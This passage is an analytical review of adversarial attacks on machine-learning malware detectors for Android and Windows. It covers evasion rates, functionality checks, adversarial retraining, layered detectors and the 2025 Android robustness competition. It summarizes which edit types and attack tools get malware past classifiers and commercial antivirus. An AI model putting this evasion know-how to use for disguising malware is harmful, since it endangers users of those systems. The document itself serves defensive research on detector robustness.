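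Robustness was generally higher with the short vector than with Drebin's features. Bostani and colleagues suggest that a small feature space leaves fewer regions without training data, so the altered examples cover more of what an attacker can reach. This fits Maiorca and colleagues' idea of learning vulnerability. Tian, Kong and colleagues similarly argue in *Density Boosts Everything* (2025) that a model can give very large weights to rare feature values without harming its training loss. Merging rare values and filling sparse regions during training gave only marginal protection against evasion on its own, but it improved the results of other defenses. Fewer features also carry less information, and the neural network's F1 score was six points lower with the short vector than with Drebin's features even before any adversarial training.

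Some of the differences in the Rubik study may be due to chance. For a decision tree on the short vector, detection under PK-Greedy was 58.1% with a training budget of 50, 18.8% with 55 and 49.2% with 60. It is hard to see why adding five features would lower detection so much more than adding ten. Bostani and colleagues fixed the random seed instead of repeating each run, because repetition would have taken too long. This makes the results reproducible but doesn't show whether another seed would have given different ones. The broad patterns, such as the large drawback for linear models, appear across many models and are more trustworthy than any single figure.

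### From changed features to changed apps

A feature-space attack can refute a claim about vectors. PAD-SMA seemed to withstand unlimited changes, but σ-binary found evasive vectors for 95% of the malware. This refutes the claim whether or not the vectors belong to working apps. Such attacks are also fast enough that researchers can test many defenses on the same files. In the Rubik study, generating one altered vector took less than a tenth of a second, while a realistic attack took over 200 seconds per app. Working out in advance which features each code change affects cut the realistic attack's time to about one second per app, but a single pass through the training data could still take 15 hours.

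It is much harder to say what a feature budget means for an attacker. With σ-binary, the median app needed only four changed features to evade the undefended network. The realistic attacks in the Rubik study were most successful against models with Drebin features at budgets of 50 to 100. The comparison is rough because the apps and detectors differ, and one figure is a median while the other is a budget. Still, I would expect a difference of this kind because real code brings side-effect features.

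## Experiments with working Windows programs

### What an attacker may change

An attack on a Windows program must produce a file that Windows will load and that still does its damage. Park and Yener (2020), in *A survey on practical adversarial examples for malware classifiers*, point out that changing even one byte of code can produce an invalid instruction. Experimenters therefore allow only edits that shouldn't affect what the program does.

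Most of these edits add material that the program never uses, such as data copied from harmless software. Others change details that Windows doesn't need to run the file, such as a timestamp. A few tools also replace instructions with equivalent ones or compress the program so that it unpacks itself when it starts. He, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *On the Security Risks of ML-based Malware Detection Systems*, note that attacks that query a detector mostly insert harmless features and leave the malicious ones intact. They suggest that changing the malicious features too could make evasion easier, so tests with current tools may understate the risk.

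In a query, the attacker submits one version of a file and sees the detector's score or verdict, which helps them choose the next version. Doan and colleagues used ready-made files, which could not be adapted to the detector in this way. The attack tool in *MAB-Malware* (2020) learns by trial and error which edits work, reuses content that has already succeeded, and then removes unnecessary edits.

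The number of queries is one budget, and the size of the change is another. EXE-Bench, the comparison of 30 Windows detectors by Ponte and colleagues, measures size by the number of bytes inserted or replaced. Its robustness score runs from 0 to 1 and is roughly the detection rate averaged over all budgets up to the largest change in the experiment. The attacks started from 5,000 programs in the EMBER test set:

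| Detector | F1 score, unaltered files | Robustness score |
|---|---|---|
| Decision trees on EMBER features | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| BBDnn (neural network on raw bytes) | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| MalConv | 0.99 | 0.18 |
| NGramConv (neural network on raw bytes) | 0.98 | 0.06 |
| ResNet18 (treats the file as an image) | 0.97 | 0.01 |

The first column barely predicts the second. But BBDnn's high score may be due partly to where the attacks insert content. The network reads only about the first 100 kilobytes of a file, and Ponte and colleagues suspect that much of the inserted content falls beyond that point. An attack that inserted its content earlier might do much better with the same number of bytes.

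### Checking that the program still works

*DroidBreaker* (2026), a study of attacks on Android detectors, divides the usual checks on altered apps into smoke tests and runtime tests. Smoke tests confirm that the app can be repackaged and, in most studies, installed, but they never run it, so they miss crashes and changes in behavior. Runtime tests run the app, but typically only to see whether it starts without crashing. Ransomware that starts normally but fails to encrypt anything would pass both.

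*Creating Valid Adversarial Examples of Malware* (Kozák, Jureček and colleagues, 2023) lists 11 earlier attacks, seven of which had no experimental check that the edited programs still worked. For their own check, the researchers used harmless programs, because malware may detect the sandbox and hide its behavior. They ran each program three times before an edit and three times after it, recording the system functions it called, the processes it started and the actions that the sandbox recognized. A record from an edited program matched if it agreed at least 95% with one from an original run, and a program passed if at least two records matched. The table shows how many of 100 programs passed after a single edit by each of four attack tools, including the researchers' own, AMG.

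| Edit | Gym-malware | Pesidious | MAB-Malware | AMG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Append content to the end of the file | 100 | 99 | 100 | 100 |
| Rename a section | 89 | 89 | 99 | 100 |
| Add a section | 4 | 85 | 75 | 98 |
| Add an import | 20 | 42 | not available | 66 |
| Remove the certificate | 22 | not available | 90 | 91 |

Whether an edit breaks a program depends heavily on the tool that makes it. Adding a section broke 96 programs with one tool and two with another. Attacks also combine edits, which this experiment didn't test. If each of five edits independently left 95% of programs working, only about 77% would still work after all five. The check is also more lenient than it sounds, because the published pseudocode adds up matches over all three runs, so a program could pass when one kind of record matched twice.

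Testing the altered malware itself is more direct, but a difference in behavior doesn't always mean that the edit broke something. *Tarallo* (2025), which attacks detectors that monitor behavior, ran the original and altered versions five times each and found the same functionality in 89% of cases. Some of the remaining differences may be due to chance, since a program doesn't always behave identically in two runs. A study that runs each version only once can't tell whether the edit caused a difference.

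Functionality checks can also change which files an evasion rate describes. *Binary Black-box Evasion Attacks Against Deep Learning-based Static Malware Detectors* (2020) excluded more than 90% of its original collection as nonfunctional, then compared behavior reports for 6,037 malicious files before and after alteration. Leaving out malware that can't harm anyone makes sense, but the remaining files may not be typical of the collection.

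### The 77,943 altered files

In *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type*, Košťál and Jureček (2026) published altered versions of 77,943 malicious Windows files. The originals come from RawMal-TF, a public collection in two parts. One has 44,607 files from 17 malware families, and the other has 34,327 distinct Windows programs of 14 types, such as spyware and trojans. Košťál and Jureček ran five attack tools on both parts, including one in two configurations, and kept at most one altered version of each file. They chose the version with the lowest score from a detector trained on EMBER2018, preferring versions no more than 1.5 times the size of the original.

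They report evasion rates of 98.35% for the family part and 92.20% for the type part. The denominator is the number of files that the detector caught before the attack. From their counts one can also work out the risk gap on malware:

| | Family part | Type part |
|---|---|---|
| Files detected before alteration | 18,750 | 25,204 |
| Of these, files that evaded detection afterwards | 18,441 | 23,239 |
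| Evasion rate | 98.35% | 92.20% |
| Malware missed before the attack | 58% | 26% |
| Malware missed under attack | 99% | 94% |
| Risk gap on malware | 41 points | 68 points |

The rate of over 98% therefore applies to only one part of the dataset, and the rate for both parts together is 94.8%. The part with the higher evasion rate also has the smaller risk gap, because the detector already missed most of that malware before alteration. The table counts a file as missed if the detector misses either the original or the altered version, so it includes 3,219 files that the detector missed originally but flagged after alteration.

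Keeping only the best version of each file doesn't inflate the figure as a measure of adversarial risk, because an attacker with all five tools could make the same choice. Košťál and Jureček also included in the denominator the 309 detected files in the family part and the 1,965 in the type part that no tool successfully disguised. But the figure would overstate what any single tool can do, because the tools together produced between two and three candidates for each file kept.

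The more serious problem is that Košťál and Jureček didn't check whether the altered files still worked. They considered this beyond the scope of the study and relied on the tools to make only safe edits, though they acknowledged that the results can be faulty. Pesidious supplied 47.5% of the files in the family part. When Kozák and colleagues tested its method of adding an import, only 42 of 100 programs still worked. Pesidious had also returned the same output for different inputs in 2,475 cases, which Košťál and Jureček found and replaced.

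Selection could make this problem worse because it is based only on score and size. If a broken version scores lower than a working one of acceptable size, the broken one goes into the dataset. If a fifth of the successful files in the family part no longer worked, and no tool had produced a working replacement that evaded the detector, the evasion rate would fall from 98% to about 79%.

The choice of detector also limits the conclusions. EMBER2024's detector caught 97.6% of the original files in the family part, compared with 42% for the older one, and the tools had relatively little success against the newer detector. The threshold of 0.871 came from tests of the 2017 EMBER model, and Košťál and Jureček didn't check its false positive rate for the 2018 model.

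They also trained new detectors of the same general design on RawMal-TF. The detector trained on the family part missed 0.8% of ordinary malware and 26% of the altered files, while the one trained on the type part missed 2.5% of ordinary malware and 73% of the altered files. None of the tools had targeted these detectors, so a direct attack might well evade them more often.

### Retraining against the same attack

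*Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models* (2026) examines whether repeated retraining can protect a detector against MAB-Malware. It uses random forests on EMBER features and treats three malware families separately, with 250 malicious and 250 harmless files for each. The researchers chose families on which MAB-Malware had already done well against an EMBER detector.

For each family they compared three detectors. The first trained only on ordinary files, and the second retrained once on altered files that had evaded the first. The third went through several rounds. In each one, MAB-Malware attacked the latest detector, and the successful files joined those from earlier rounds in the training set. The paper calls this bilevel optimization because the defender's problem contains the attacker's, as in the min-max training of Al-Dujaili and colleagues. In the final test, MAB-Malware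 attacked each detector directly:

| Family | Training | Detection, unaltered malware | Evasion rate | Average queries per success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | Ordinary | 100% | 95.83% | 16 |
| Mokes | Retrained once | 100% | 6.25% | 932 |
| Mokes | Retrained repeatedly | 100% | 0% | none succeeded |
| Strab | Ordinary | 89% | 77.36% | 31 |
| Strab | Retrained once | 89% | 45.28% | 80 |
| Strab | Retrained repeatedly | 98% | 1.89% | 3,118 |
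| DCRat | Ordinary | 96% | 96.00% | 16 |
| DCRat | Retrained once | 98% | 90.00% | 60 |
| DCRat | Retrained repeatedly | 100% | 0% | none succeeded |

The paper also reports results on an "adversarial test set", which contains the original malware, the altered copies and the harmless files. The ordinary Mokes detector has a detection rate of 51% on this set. The figure is misleadingly high because half of the malware is unaltered and the detector catches all of it. It catches only about 4% of the altered copies.

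The improvement from repeated retraining is far too large to be chance, but the exact figures are imprecise. The percentages are consistent with test sets of about 50 malicious files per family. With no successes in 50 attempts, the true evasion rate could still be nearly 6%. For Strab, 1.89% corresponds to one file out of 53, so the average of 3,118 queries comes from a single file. The averages also exclude queries spent on files that never evaded the detector. These averages are therefore weak evidence for the paper's claim that evasion took up to a hundred times more effort.

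The training rounds also show that it is hard to know when to stop training. Against the Strab detector, the attack produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 new evasive files in successive rounds. A developer who stopped after the third round might have thought the attack was nearly exhausted. For DCRat, the attack produced 155 files in each of three rounds and then none.

Whether the gains hold against other attacks is unknown, because MAB-Malware supplied both the training files and the final test. The test was adaptive, since it targeted the finished detector, but it used the same kinds of edits as the training. Bostani and colleagues found that training against one attack may hardly help against another. An obvious next step would be to test the detector against the other tools that Košťál and Jureček used.

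The paper overstates its result for Strab by calling it the maximum achievable robustness for these features and this type of model. MAB-Malware doesn't search every allowed program, so it may have missed evasive versions. Each detector's task is also easier than a real product's, since it only has to separate one malware family from harmless software. About 50 harmless test files are far too few to measure a false positive rate of 0.1%.

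### Tests of commercial antivirus

Commercial products typically combine learned models with signatures and monitoring of running programs. In *Static Malware Detection & Subterfuge*, Fleshman, Raff and colleagues (2018) compared four unnamed products with two standalone models, MalConv and a simpler model that looks for short byte sequences. They applied up to ten random edits to each of 1,000 malicious files. After the edits, one product no longer detected 783 of the files, and the two most robust products missed 130 and 215. MalConv missed 20, and the simpler model missed three.

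The single models' apparent clear win came under conditions that favored them. Their false positive rates were 9.3% and 7.9%, compared with 0.6% to 6.6% for the products, and a detector that flags more files is generally harder to evade. Fleshman and colleagues also switched off cloud features in the products that could have uploaded the test files. Most importantly, the edits were random. They concluded that the models appeared "truly immune" to this technique, but MAB-Malware, which uses feedback to choose its edits, later got 97.7% of files past MalConv.

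The products did better in some of the other tests. When Fleshman and colleagues compressed all the files with a common packing tool, one product's detection rate fell from 99.5% to 60.8%, while another's rose from 91.9% to 95.2%. MalConv still caught 92.2% of the packed malware, but it wrongly flagged about 32% of the packed harmless files. Fleshman and colleagues also hid malicious code inside harmless programs. The single models flagged hardly any more of these programs than before. The product that did best in the packing test flagged about 33%, 22 points more than before.

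Later studies found that it matters a great deal whether an attack targets the product itself. *A Comparison of Adversarial Learning Techniques for Malware Detection* (2023) summarizes the results for MAB-Malware. Košťál and Jureček report results for MalwareTotal, a newer tool that they also used for their dataset, and Kozák and colleagues report the figures for AMG.

| Attack | Evasion of the targeted model | Transfer to products | Direct attack on products |
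|---|---|---|---|
| MAB-Malware | 74–97% | up to 7% | 32–48% |
| AMG, trained on an EMBER detector | 53.84% | 2.31% on average | not reported |
| AMG, random edits | not applicable | 11.65% on average | not reported |
| MalwareTotal | 98.67% | not reported | 92.63% and 98.52% |

AMG's trained version did worse against the products than random edits, apparently because it had learned to exploit weaknesses in one model that the products didn't share. The direct attacks were much more successful, and MalwareTotal did about as well against two products as against the EMBER detector.

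The newest test is by Košťál and Jureček, who ran their altered files through the 70 antivirus engines on VirusTotal. Some engines were highly vulnerable, but most of the ten leading products they singled out resisted well. As with AMG, tools that had targeted the EMBER detector transferred poorly to the leading products. Vendors may configure their engines differently on VirusTotal, for example without cloud-based analysis, so customers' versions may be harder to evade. The missing functionality check also matters here, because a product that runs an altered file has good reason to let it pass if the file no longer does anything malicious.

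### A layered detector built for testing

Vendors keep the design of their products secret, which makes it hard to find out which part of a product fails. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026), in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, therefore built a layered detector of their own, called OBELISK:

| Layer | What it does | Approximate cost per file |
|---|---|---|
| Signatures | Compares the file with 236 public malware rules and a list of 2,648 known Windows files | hundredths of a second |
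| Static model | Scores EMBER features with decision trees | 0.26 seconds to extract the features |
| Behavior model | Runs the file in an emulator (simulated Windows) and scores the report with a neural network | 8.1 seconds to run the emulator |

A match in the first layer settles the verdict immediately. In the standard version, the static model can flag a file but can't clear it, so every file it doesn't flag goes on to the behavior model. This is slow, because nearly all harmless files have to go through the emulator.

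The faster versions also use the static model to accept files as harmless. If $p$ is its estimated probability that a file is malicious, the system accepts the file when $p \le \delta$ and flags it when $p \ge 1-\delta$. Only files in between reach the behavior model. Ponte and colleagues combined each of 12 values of $\delta$ between 0.0001 and 0.037 with three training schemes. The first trains both models on all the data, the second trains the static model only on files that the signatures leave undecided, and the third also trains the behavior model only on files that the earlier layers leave undecided. With the standard version, this makes 37 systems.

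The test set had 17,495 malicious and 19,809 harmless files. The version that was quickest to train, which used the third scheme and the largest $\delta$, detected about 96% of the malware with a false positive rate of about 1%. Sending more files to the behavior model lowered the detection rate, because that model is less accurate than the static one. The standard version took at least four seconds per file on average, roughly ten times as long as most of the others, and at least 100 hours to train.

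These detection rates may be somewhat optimistic because Ponte and colleagues chose the thresholds from the test results, a practice that Nguyen and colleagues criticized. Ponte and colleagues also left out files that the emulator couldn't process, though a real product would have to give a verdict on them. The emulator had failed on about 22% of the training files.

The attacks modified 700 malicious files by either inserting content from harmless programs or appending bytes, with up to 500 queries per attack. The four attackers differed in what they knew about the system: nothing, only the signatures, only the static model, or both. Each attacker prepared files against the layers it knew, using a public model in place of the static one if that was unknown, and then tried them on the whole system. A file counted as lost if any of the attacker's methods worked.

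The attacks transferred better when the attackers knew more. In the standard version, signatures stopped about 75% of attacks by attackers who didn't know the rules, but only about 25% of attacks by those who did. Some of the difference arose because content copied from harmless programs sometimes matched a malware rule, and attackers who knew the rules could avoid such content.

The behavior model helped only when it was trained on the full set of reports. In the system that took the fewest resources to train, it was trained on only 3,373 reports and stopped almost none of the attacks that reached it. That system also had the largest $\delta$, so many altered files never reached the behavior model. An attacker only had to get past the signatures and obtain a low enough score from the static model. Neither weakness is apparent from the system's 96% detection rate on ordinary malware.

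The standard version was the most robust against almost every kind of attacker. Ponte and colleagues show the detection rates of the whole systems under attack only in plots, but they report that the best version with the third training scheme trailed the standard one by less than 10% on average. Even failed attacks slowed the systems down, because altered files are larger and more of them reach the emulator.

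No attack targeted the behavior model or the complete system, so all the measured risks are lower bounds. A direct attack might do the most damage to the standard version and change the ranking, so it would not necessarily strengthen the comparison between versions, as Ponte and colleagues argue it would. They ruled out such an attack because of the time it would take. At 8.1 seconds per query, 500 queries take a little over an hour per file, and attacking all 700 files would take about a month on one machine. This is a real obstacle for researchers who want to compare 37 systems, but not for a criminal who needs to disguise only one file.

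### Does one model's risk gap predict a product's failure?

The main reason for doubt is that files prepared against a public model rarely get past commercial products. Also, if any layer of a system can flag a file and none can clear it, an altered file has to evade every layer, so the system can't miss more of the altered files than its most robust layer does.

But a low transfer rate shows only that files prepared to evade one detector usually fail to evade another. Direct attacks on products succeeded far more often. Several layers don't guarantee robustness either, since random edits caused all four products in the 2018 study to miss many more files than the single models did. Ponte and colleagues warn that testing one component can overstate or understate the risk. Other layers may stop files that evade it, but attackers can also concentrate on the files that consistently get past every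 layer.

OBELISK suggests that the amount of malware a system misses depends heavily on whether the tested model can clear a file by itself. Suppose that 1,000 malicious files are altered and 800 of them evade a static model. Signatures catch 300 of these, and a behavior model catches half of the remaining 500, so 250 get through. Now suppose that the static model can clear files with very low scores, and that 400 of the 500 have such scores. The behavior model sees only the other 100 and catches 50, so 450 get through. The static model's evasion rate is 80% in both systems, but the second system misses almost twice as much malware.

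A large risk gap in one model is therefore a much stronger warning about a product in which that model gives the final verdict on most files. In the faster versions of OBELISK, the static model did this for about 80% of the test set. Vendors rarely disclose the corresponding figure for their products, so outsiders can't work out a product's risk gap from that of a similar public model and have to attack the product itself.

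## The Android robustness competition of 2025

A competition at SaTML 2025, a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning, tested Android malware detectors under common rules, so their results are easier to compare than figures from separate papers. *Robust Android Malware Detection Competition*, by the organizers Sotgiu, Pintor and colleagues, describes separate tracks for attacks and for drift, the loss of accuracy as apps change over time.

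### Rules and scores

The competition used a benchmark from ELSA, a European research network on safe AI. Entrants train their detectors on 75,000 apps from 2017 to 2019, with nine harmless apps for every malicious one. The two robustness tracks test on 5,000 harmless and 1,250 malicious apps from January 2020 to June 2022, so some errors on unaltered malware may reflect the age of the training data. ELSA counts an app as malicious if at least ten VirusTotal engines flag it and as harmless if none does, and drops the apps in between. Detectors must not run the apps or use signatures, and their false positive rate must not exceed 1%.

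The feature-space track uses Drebin's features, and the training apps contain 1,461,078 of them. An automated search, guided by the detector's score, changes up to 25, 50 or 100 features in each malicious app's vector. Some kinds of feature can only be added, because removing them could break the app. The detector that catches the most malware at 100 changes wins. In the problem-space track, a similar search edits the apps themselves. The third track measures drift on unaltered apps from four successive test sets.

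The table gives detection rates in percent from *DeepTrust* (Pulido-Cortázar, Gibert and Manyà, 2025), which describes the detector that won the feature-space track. The organizers' page gives no scores. The ordinary neural network comes from the paper's own experiments and was not a competition entry.

| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes | Altered apps |
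|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 | 77.7 |
| SecSVM | 0.44 | 75.4 | 15.0 | 10.6 | 5.4 | 11.7 |
| SVM-CB | 0.82 | 75.4 | 4.2 | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.9 |
| C-PCT | 0.40 | 59.6 | 4.6 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 35.8 |
| Drebin | 0.36 | 77.3 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 3.8 |
| Ordinary network | 0.38 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 | not reported |

SecSVM is a linear detector that spreads its weights more evenly than Drebin, so changing a few of an app's features affects its output less. SVM-CB, also linear, limits the weights of features whose usefulness changes over time. C-PCT is a neural network trained on the apps in chronological order to keep its earlier correct predictions.

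A single ranking would have hidden how each detector's performance varied between tests. Drebin caught almost as much unaltered malware as DeepTrust, but it caught none at 100 changes. Drebin also won the drift track, where the score summarizes the F1 scores on the four test sets, with 0.793 to DeepTrust's 0.782. C-PCT did best among the official entries on altered apps but came last on drift.

DeepTrust won by a wide margin, but it had few competitors. Drebin and SecSVM were baselines, and some of the organizers had co-written the papers that introduced SVM-CB and C-PCT. Nobody entered PAD-SMA or the other defenses that Jafari and Shameli-Sendi attacked. DeepTrust also flagged 49 harmless apps, two short of disqualification, while SecSVM flagged 22. A lower threshold would have helped SecSVM, though probably not enough to close the 28-point gap at 25 changes.

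The competition seems not to have had a second edition at the conference in 2026. SaTML's *Competitions* lists four contests for that year, none on malware. CISPA, the research center that coordinates ELSA, says the network's extended term ends at the end of August 2026.

### The ordinary network's risk gap

Malware makes up 20% of the robustness test set. At that mix, the ordinary network's detection rates translate into these errors:

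| Changes allowed | Malicious apps missed | Harmless apps flagged | Share of all 6,250 apps misclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 307 | 19 | 5.2% |
| 25 | 1,059 | 19 | 17.2% |
| 50 | 1,108 | 19 | 18.0% |
| 100 | 1,185 | 19 | 19.3% |

The empirical risk is 5.2%. At 100 changes, the measured adversarial risk is 19.3%, which is 14 percentage points higher and barely below the 20% risk of a program that labels every app harmless. On malware alone, the error rate rises from 24.6% to 94.8%, a gap of 70 points.

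DeepTrust's empirical risk is almost the same, at 5.1%. Its adversarial risk at 100 changes is 16.8%, and its gap on malware alone is 58 points. DeepTrust's advantage is larger at 25 changes, where it misses 709 malicious apps and the ordinary network misses 1,059. Neither the empirical risk nor the result at the largest budget shows this larger advantage.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe the feature-space track as a worst-case scenario, and ELSA's rules likewise assume an attacker who knows the model. But the search they describe uses only the features and the detector's scores, and there is some evidence that it missed evasive vectors. In *DroidBreaker*, which two of the organizers co-wrote, an attacker who knew SecSVM's weights evaded it on all 100 test apps by changing an average of 6.2 features. In the competition, SecSVM still caught 15% of the malware at 25 changes. The two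 studies used different apps and feature lists, so the comparison is only suggestive. For the linear detectors, though, the organizers could have calculated the worst allowed vector almost directly from the weights.

### How DeepTrust reaches a verdict

DeepTrust contains two neural networks of the same size, adversarially trained at different strengths. For the strong network, training altered up to 100 features per app and reused each batch of apps ten times while refining the alterations. For the weak network, it altered up to 75 features per app and used each batch twice.

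The strong network also used label smoothing, which replaces the labels 1 and 0 with less extreme targets, to make it less overconfident. Each target was the average of the true label and a random forest's score. If the forest gave a malicious app a score of 0.6, the network's target was 0.8 instead of 1.

A new app goes through these steps:

1. If the strong network's score is at least 0.78, DeepTrust flags the app.
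2. Otherwise the weak network scores it, and DeepTrust flags the app if that score is at least 0.5.
3. If neither score is high enough, an anomaly detector trained on harmless apps decides whether to accept the weak network's verdict. If not, DeepTrust goes back to the strong network's score and flags the app if it is at least 0.5.

To evade DeepTrust, malware therefore has to get a low score from both networks. This requirement probably rules out some alterations that would fool either network alone, which would make the detector more robust. But using the networks in sequence can also mislead an attacker's search. Suppose that the strong network gives an app 0.80 and the weak one gives it 0.95. DeepTrust reports 0.80. An alteration then lowers the strong network's score to 0.77, so DeepTrust switches to the weak network and reports 0.95. The attacker has made progress, but the reported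 score has gone up, so a search that looks for lower scores is likely to discard the alteration.

This unpredictability, which Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues regard as a strength, helps only against attackers who don't know how the detector works. An attacker with a copy of DeepTrust could track each network's score separately and see whether the attack was making progress. Some of the apparent robustness may therefore be what Uesato and colleagues call obscurity. PAD-SMA's evasion rate rose from about 3% to 95% when an attack targeted both of its models, and nobody has reported a comparable test of DeepTrust. A proof of robustness would not depend on how well an attack searches for evasive changes, and *More Is Never Less* uses this approach for additive attacks on Android detectors.

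The competition's format adds to this concern because entrants had the attack code in advance. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues chose their training settings partly by how well the detector caught apps held back from training under feature-space attacks of 25, 50 and 100 changes. Entrants could thus adapt their defenses to an attack that didn't adapt in response. In practice, attackers usually have the advantage because they can study a detector after its release.

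### What each part contributes

An ablation study removes or isolates parts of a system to see what each one does. Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues ran one by starting from the ordinary network, adding one technique at a time and dropping the 1% limit on false positives. The last three rows of the table are from their competition results, which used networks of a different size and different training settings. All figures are percentages.

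| Detector | False positives | No attack | 25 changes | 50 changes | 100 changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 0.38 | 75.4 | 15.3 | 11.4 | 5.2 |
| Label smoothing only | 0.46 | 77.4 | 20.6 | 14.4 | 5.8 |
| Adversarial training only, 75 features | 1.06 | 81.4 | 31.4 | 17.3 | 10.0 |
| Adversarial training only, 100 features | 1.56 | 84.2 | 37.7 | 17.6 | 9.6 |
| DeepTrust's weak network | 0.44 | 75.5 | 17.0 | 9.6 | 4.3 |
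| DeepTrust's strong network | 1.70 | 80.2 | 47.0 | 26.6 | 12.4 |
| DeepTrust | 0.98 | 78.3 | 43.3 | 33.8 | 19.9 |

Adversarial training appears to help much more than label smoothing. But the adversarially trained networks also flag three to four times as many harmless apps as the ordinary one and catch more unaltered malware, so some of their advantage under attack may come from flagging more apps in general. This is more plausible because DeepTrust's weak network, which had the same adversarial training settings as the network in the third row, has a false positive rate of only 0.44% and withstands attacks no better than the ordinary network. Comparing all the networks at the same false positive rate would show how much of the gain is real.

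The strong network alone is fairly robust, but it flags 85 harmless apps, too many for the competition. Placing it in the sequence cut this number to 49. Detection at 25 changes fell by almost 4 points, but detection at 100 changes rose by 7.5.

Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues credit the sequence's success to the differences between its networks. To test this, they paired the ordinary network with each of four others in a simpler sequence without the anomaly detector. The least similar pair, judged by the correlation between raw scores (0.82), caught 40.1% of malware at 25 changes, the best result in the ablation.

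However, two rows of the published results seem to have been swapped. The thresholds in this simpler sequence make it flag an app whenever either network would. It must therefore catch at least as much unaltered malware as either network alone, and its false positive rate can't exceed the sum of theirs. The paper reports that the sequence with the network trained on 100 altered features catches 82.2% of unaltered malware, but that network catches 84.2% by itself. For the sequence with the 75-feature network, the paper reports a false positive rate of 1.66%, but the rates of its two networks add up to 1.44%. Swapping the two rows resolves both contradictions.

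A pair with a correlation of 0.87 would then have the best result. Adding the ordinary network would raise detection at 25 changes by 2.9, 5.8, 2.4 and 5.8 points, in order from the most similar pair to the least similar. The sequence helps in every case, but the gain doesn't clearly depend on how dissimilar the two detectors are.

The more robust 75-feature network caught 31.4% of malware at 25 changes by itself, but 21.3% when its scores were averaged with the ordinary network's. Averaging also halved the number of false positives, so the threshold could explain part of this difference too.

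### Why altered apps did less damage

DeepTrust, which was not an official entry in this track, had a detection rate that fell only from 78.3% to 77.7% on altered apps, a loss of eight apps out of 1,250. The next best detector, C-PCT, fell from 59.2% to 35.8%. These results do not by themselves show that the feature-space results exaggerate the danger or that attacks with real apps are much weaker.

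This explanation doesn't fit the other detectors very well. Drebin caught 3.8% of the altered apps and SecSVM 11.7%, not much more than they caught in the feature-space track at 100 changes, so requiring attackers to produce a real app did little to protect these detectors.

Attackers in the feature-space track also knew which features the detector used, whereas those in the problem-space track knew neither the features nor the model, though they could still see the scores. The budgets may also differ. ELSA's rules limit the amount of data added to an app, while Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues describe a limit of 100 altered features. Each query in the problem-space track also requires building an app and extracting its features, so a long search takes a lot of computing time.

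To separate the effect of knowledge from that of realism, an experimenter could vary the two independently. The competition supplies only two of the four results needed for DeepTrust:

| | Attacker edits vectors | Attacker edits apps |
|---|---|---|
| Knows the features | 19.9% detected | not measured |
| Doesn't know the features | not measured | 77.7% detected |

All four tests should use the same malware and the same number of queries, and should count the features that actually change, including side effects. The most informative missing test is one where the attacker edits apps and knows the features. A detection rate near 20% would mean that lack of knowledge had held the attacker back, and a rate near 78% would mean that the difficulty of changing real apps had. For the other missing test, the experimenter could hide what each number in the vector stands for, so that the attacker could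 change numbers and watch the score but couldn't pick features typical of harmless apps. An attacker with a copy of both networks would also be worth testing, since knowing the features doesn't reveal how DeepTrust combines its scores.

*DroidBreaker* reports a version of the missing comparison for Drebin and SecSVM. With full knowledge of the model and at most 50 changed features, its attack on real apps evaded both detectors every time, as did a feature-space attack. Both attacks needed to change an average of 1.0 feature for Drebin and 6.2 for SecSVM. For these two detectors, having to modify real apps made evasion almost no harder for a well-informed attacker. This makes attackers' lack of knowledge a more likely explanation for DeepTrust's good result too, but doesn't prove it, because DeepTrust isn't linear and the study didn't test it.

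The quality of an attack affects its success rate even when attackers have the same knowledge of the detector. With 40 queries and no knowledge of the model, an older attack evaded Drebin on 31% of apps from the ELSA benchmark and SecSVM on 33%. Under the same conditions, DroidBreaker's attack evaded Drebin on 96% and SecSVM on 95%.

The altered apps in the competition may not all have worked, either. The organizers' tool discards edits that prevent an app from being built, and Pulido-Cortázar and colleagues say this ensures that the apps work. *DroidBreaker* gives good reason to doubt that, because all 100 apps from one earlier attack passed an installation check, but only 8 of the 50 that the researchers then ran behaved like the originals. Broken apps would make the detectors in the competition look worse than they are. They can't explain DeepTrust's high score, because DeepTrust still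 flagged nearly all the malware it had caught before the apps were altered.

### Does training on vectors protect against altered apps?

DeepTrust's training altered only feature vectors, yet the detector held up well against altered apps. Earlier Android experiments were less encouraging. Berger, Dvir and colleagues (2022), in *Do You Think You Can Hold Me?*, retrained detectors either on altered vectors or on real altered apps, then tested them on 100 altered malicious apps. They produced the vectors by greedy search for a lower score and by adding random noise. They started the retraining from only 40 malicious apps, to imitate a developer with few examples of a new attack.

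They used Drebin's linear model, a neural network on the same features, and MaMaDroid, which models how often parts of an app's code call one another. The table gives the percentage of altered apps detected, for some of the combinations:

| Detector and type of alteration | No retraining | Retrained on vectors (greedy, noise) | Retrained on the same type of altered app |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin, concealed function calls | 65 | 80, 69 | 90 |
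| Drebin, concealed permission requests | 42 | 53, 55 | 88 |
| Neural network, concealed permission requests | 61 | 50, 62 | 88 |
| MaMaDroid, rearranged code | 0 | 0, 0 | 96 |

Training on vectors helped Drebin somewhat, had no effect on MaMaDroid, and in one case made the neural network worse. Berger and colleagues conclude that feature-space attacks are a poor substitute for real ones. They explain that rearranging the code shifts values from some of MaMaDroid's features to others in a pattern that the vector attacks didn't reproduce.

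The comparison favors real apps, however, because the last column tests each detector on the type of alteration it had trained on, a match defenders usually can't count on. Berger and colleagues also tested the retrained detectors on other alterations and found that training on real apps was not enough by itself. After retraining on apps with encrypted text, Drebin detected 51% of the apps with concealed permission requests, slightly less than after either kind of training on vectors. When it was retrained on apps with concealed function calls instead, it detected 75%. Retraining the neural network on either kind of app lowered its detection of concealed permission requests by 7 points. With 100 test apps, chance could explain differences of a few points, but the 24-point difference between Drebin's two results is much harder to attribute to chance.

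Training examples therefore seem to help when they change features as the later attack does, whether or not they come from real apps. Bostani and colleagues' results fit this, since training on unrealistic vectors sometimes protected their detectors better than training on realistic ones. DeepTrust's training may have been more effective than Berger and colleagues' because it removed only removable features and kept generating new alterations as the networks learned.

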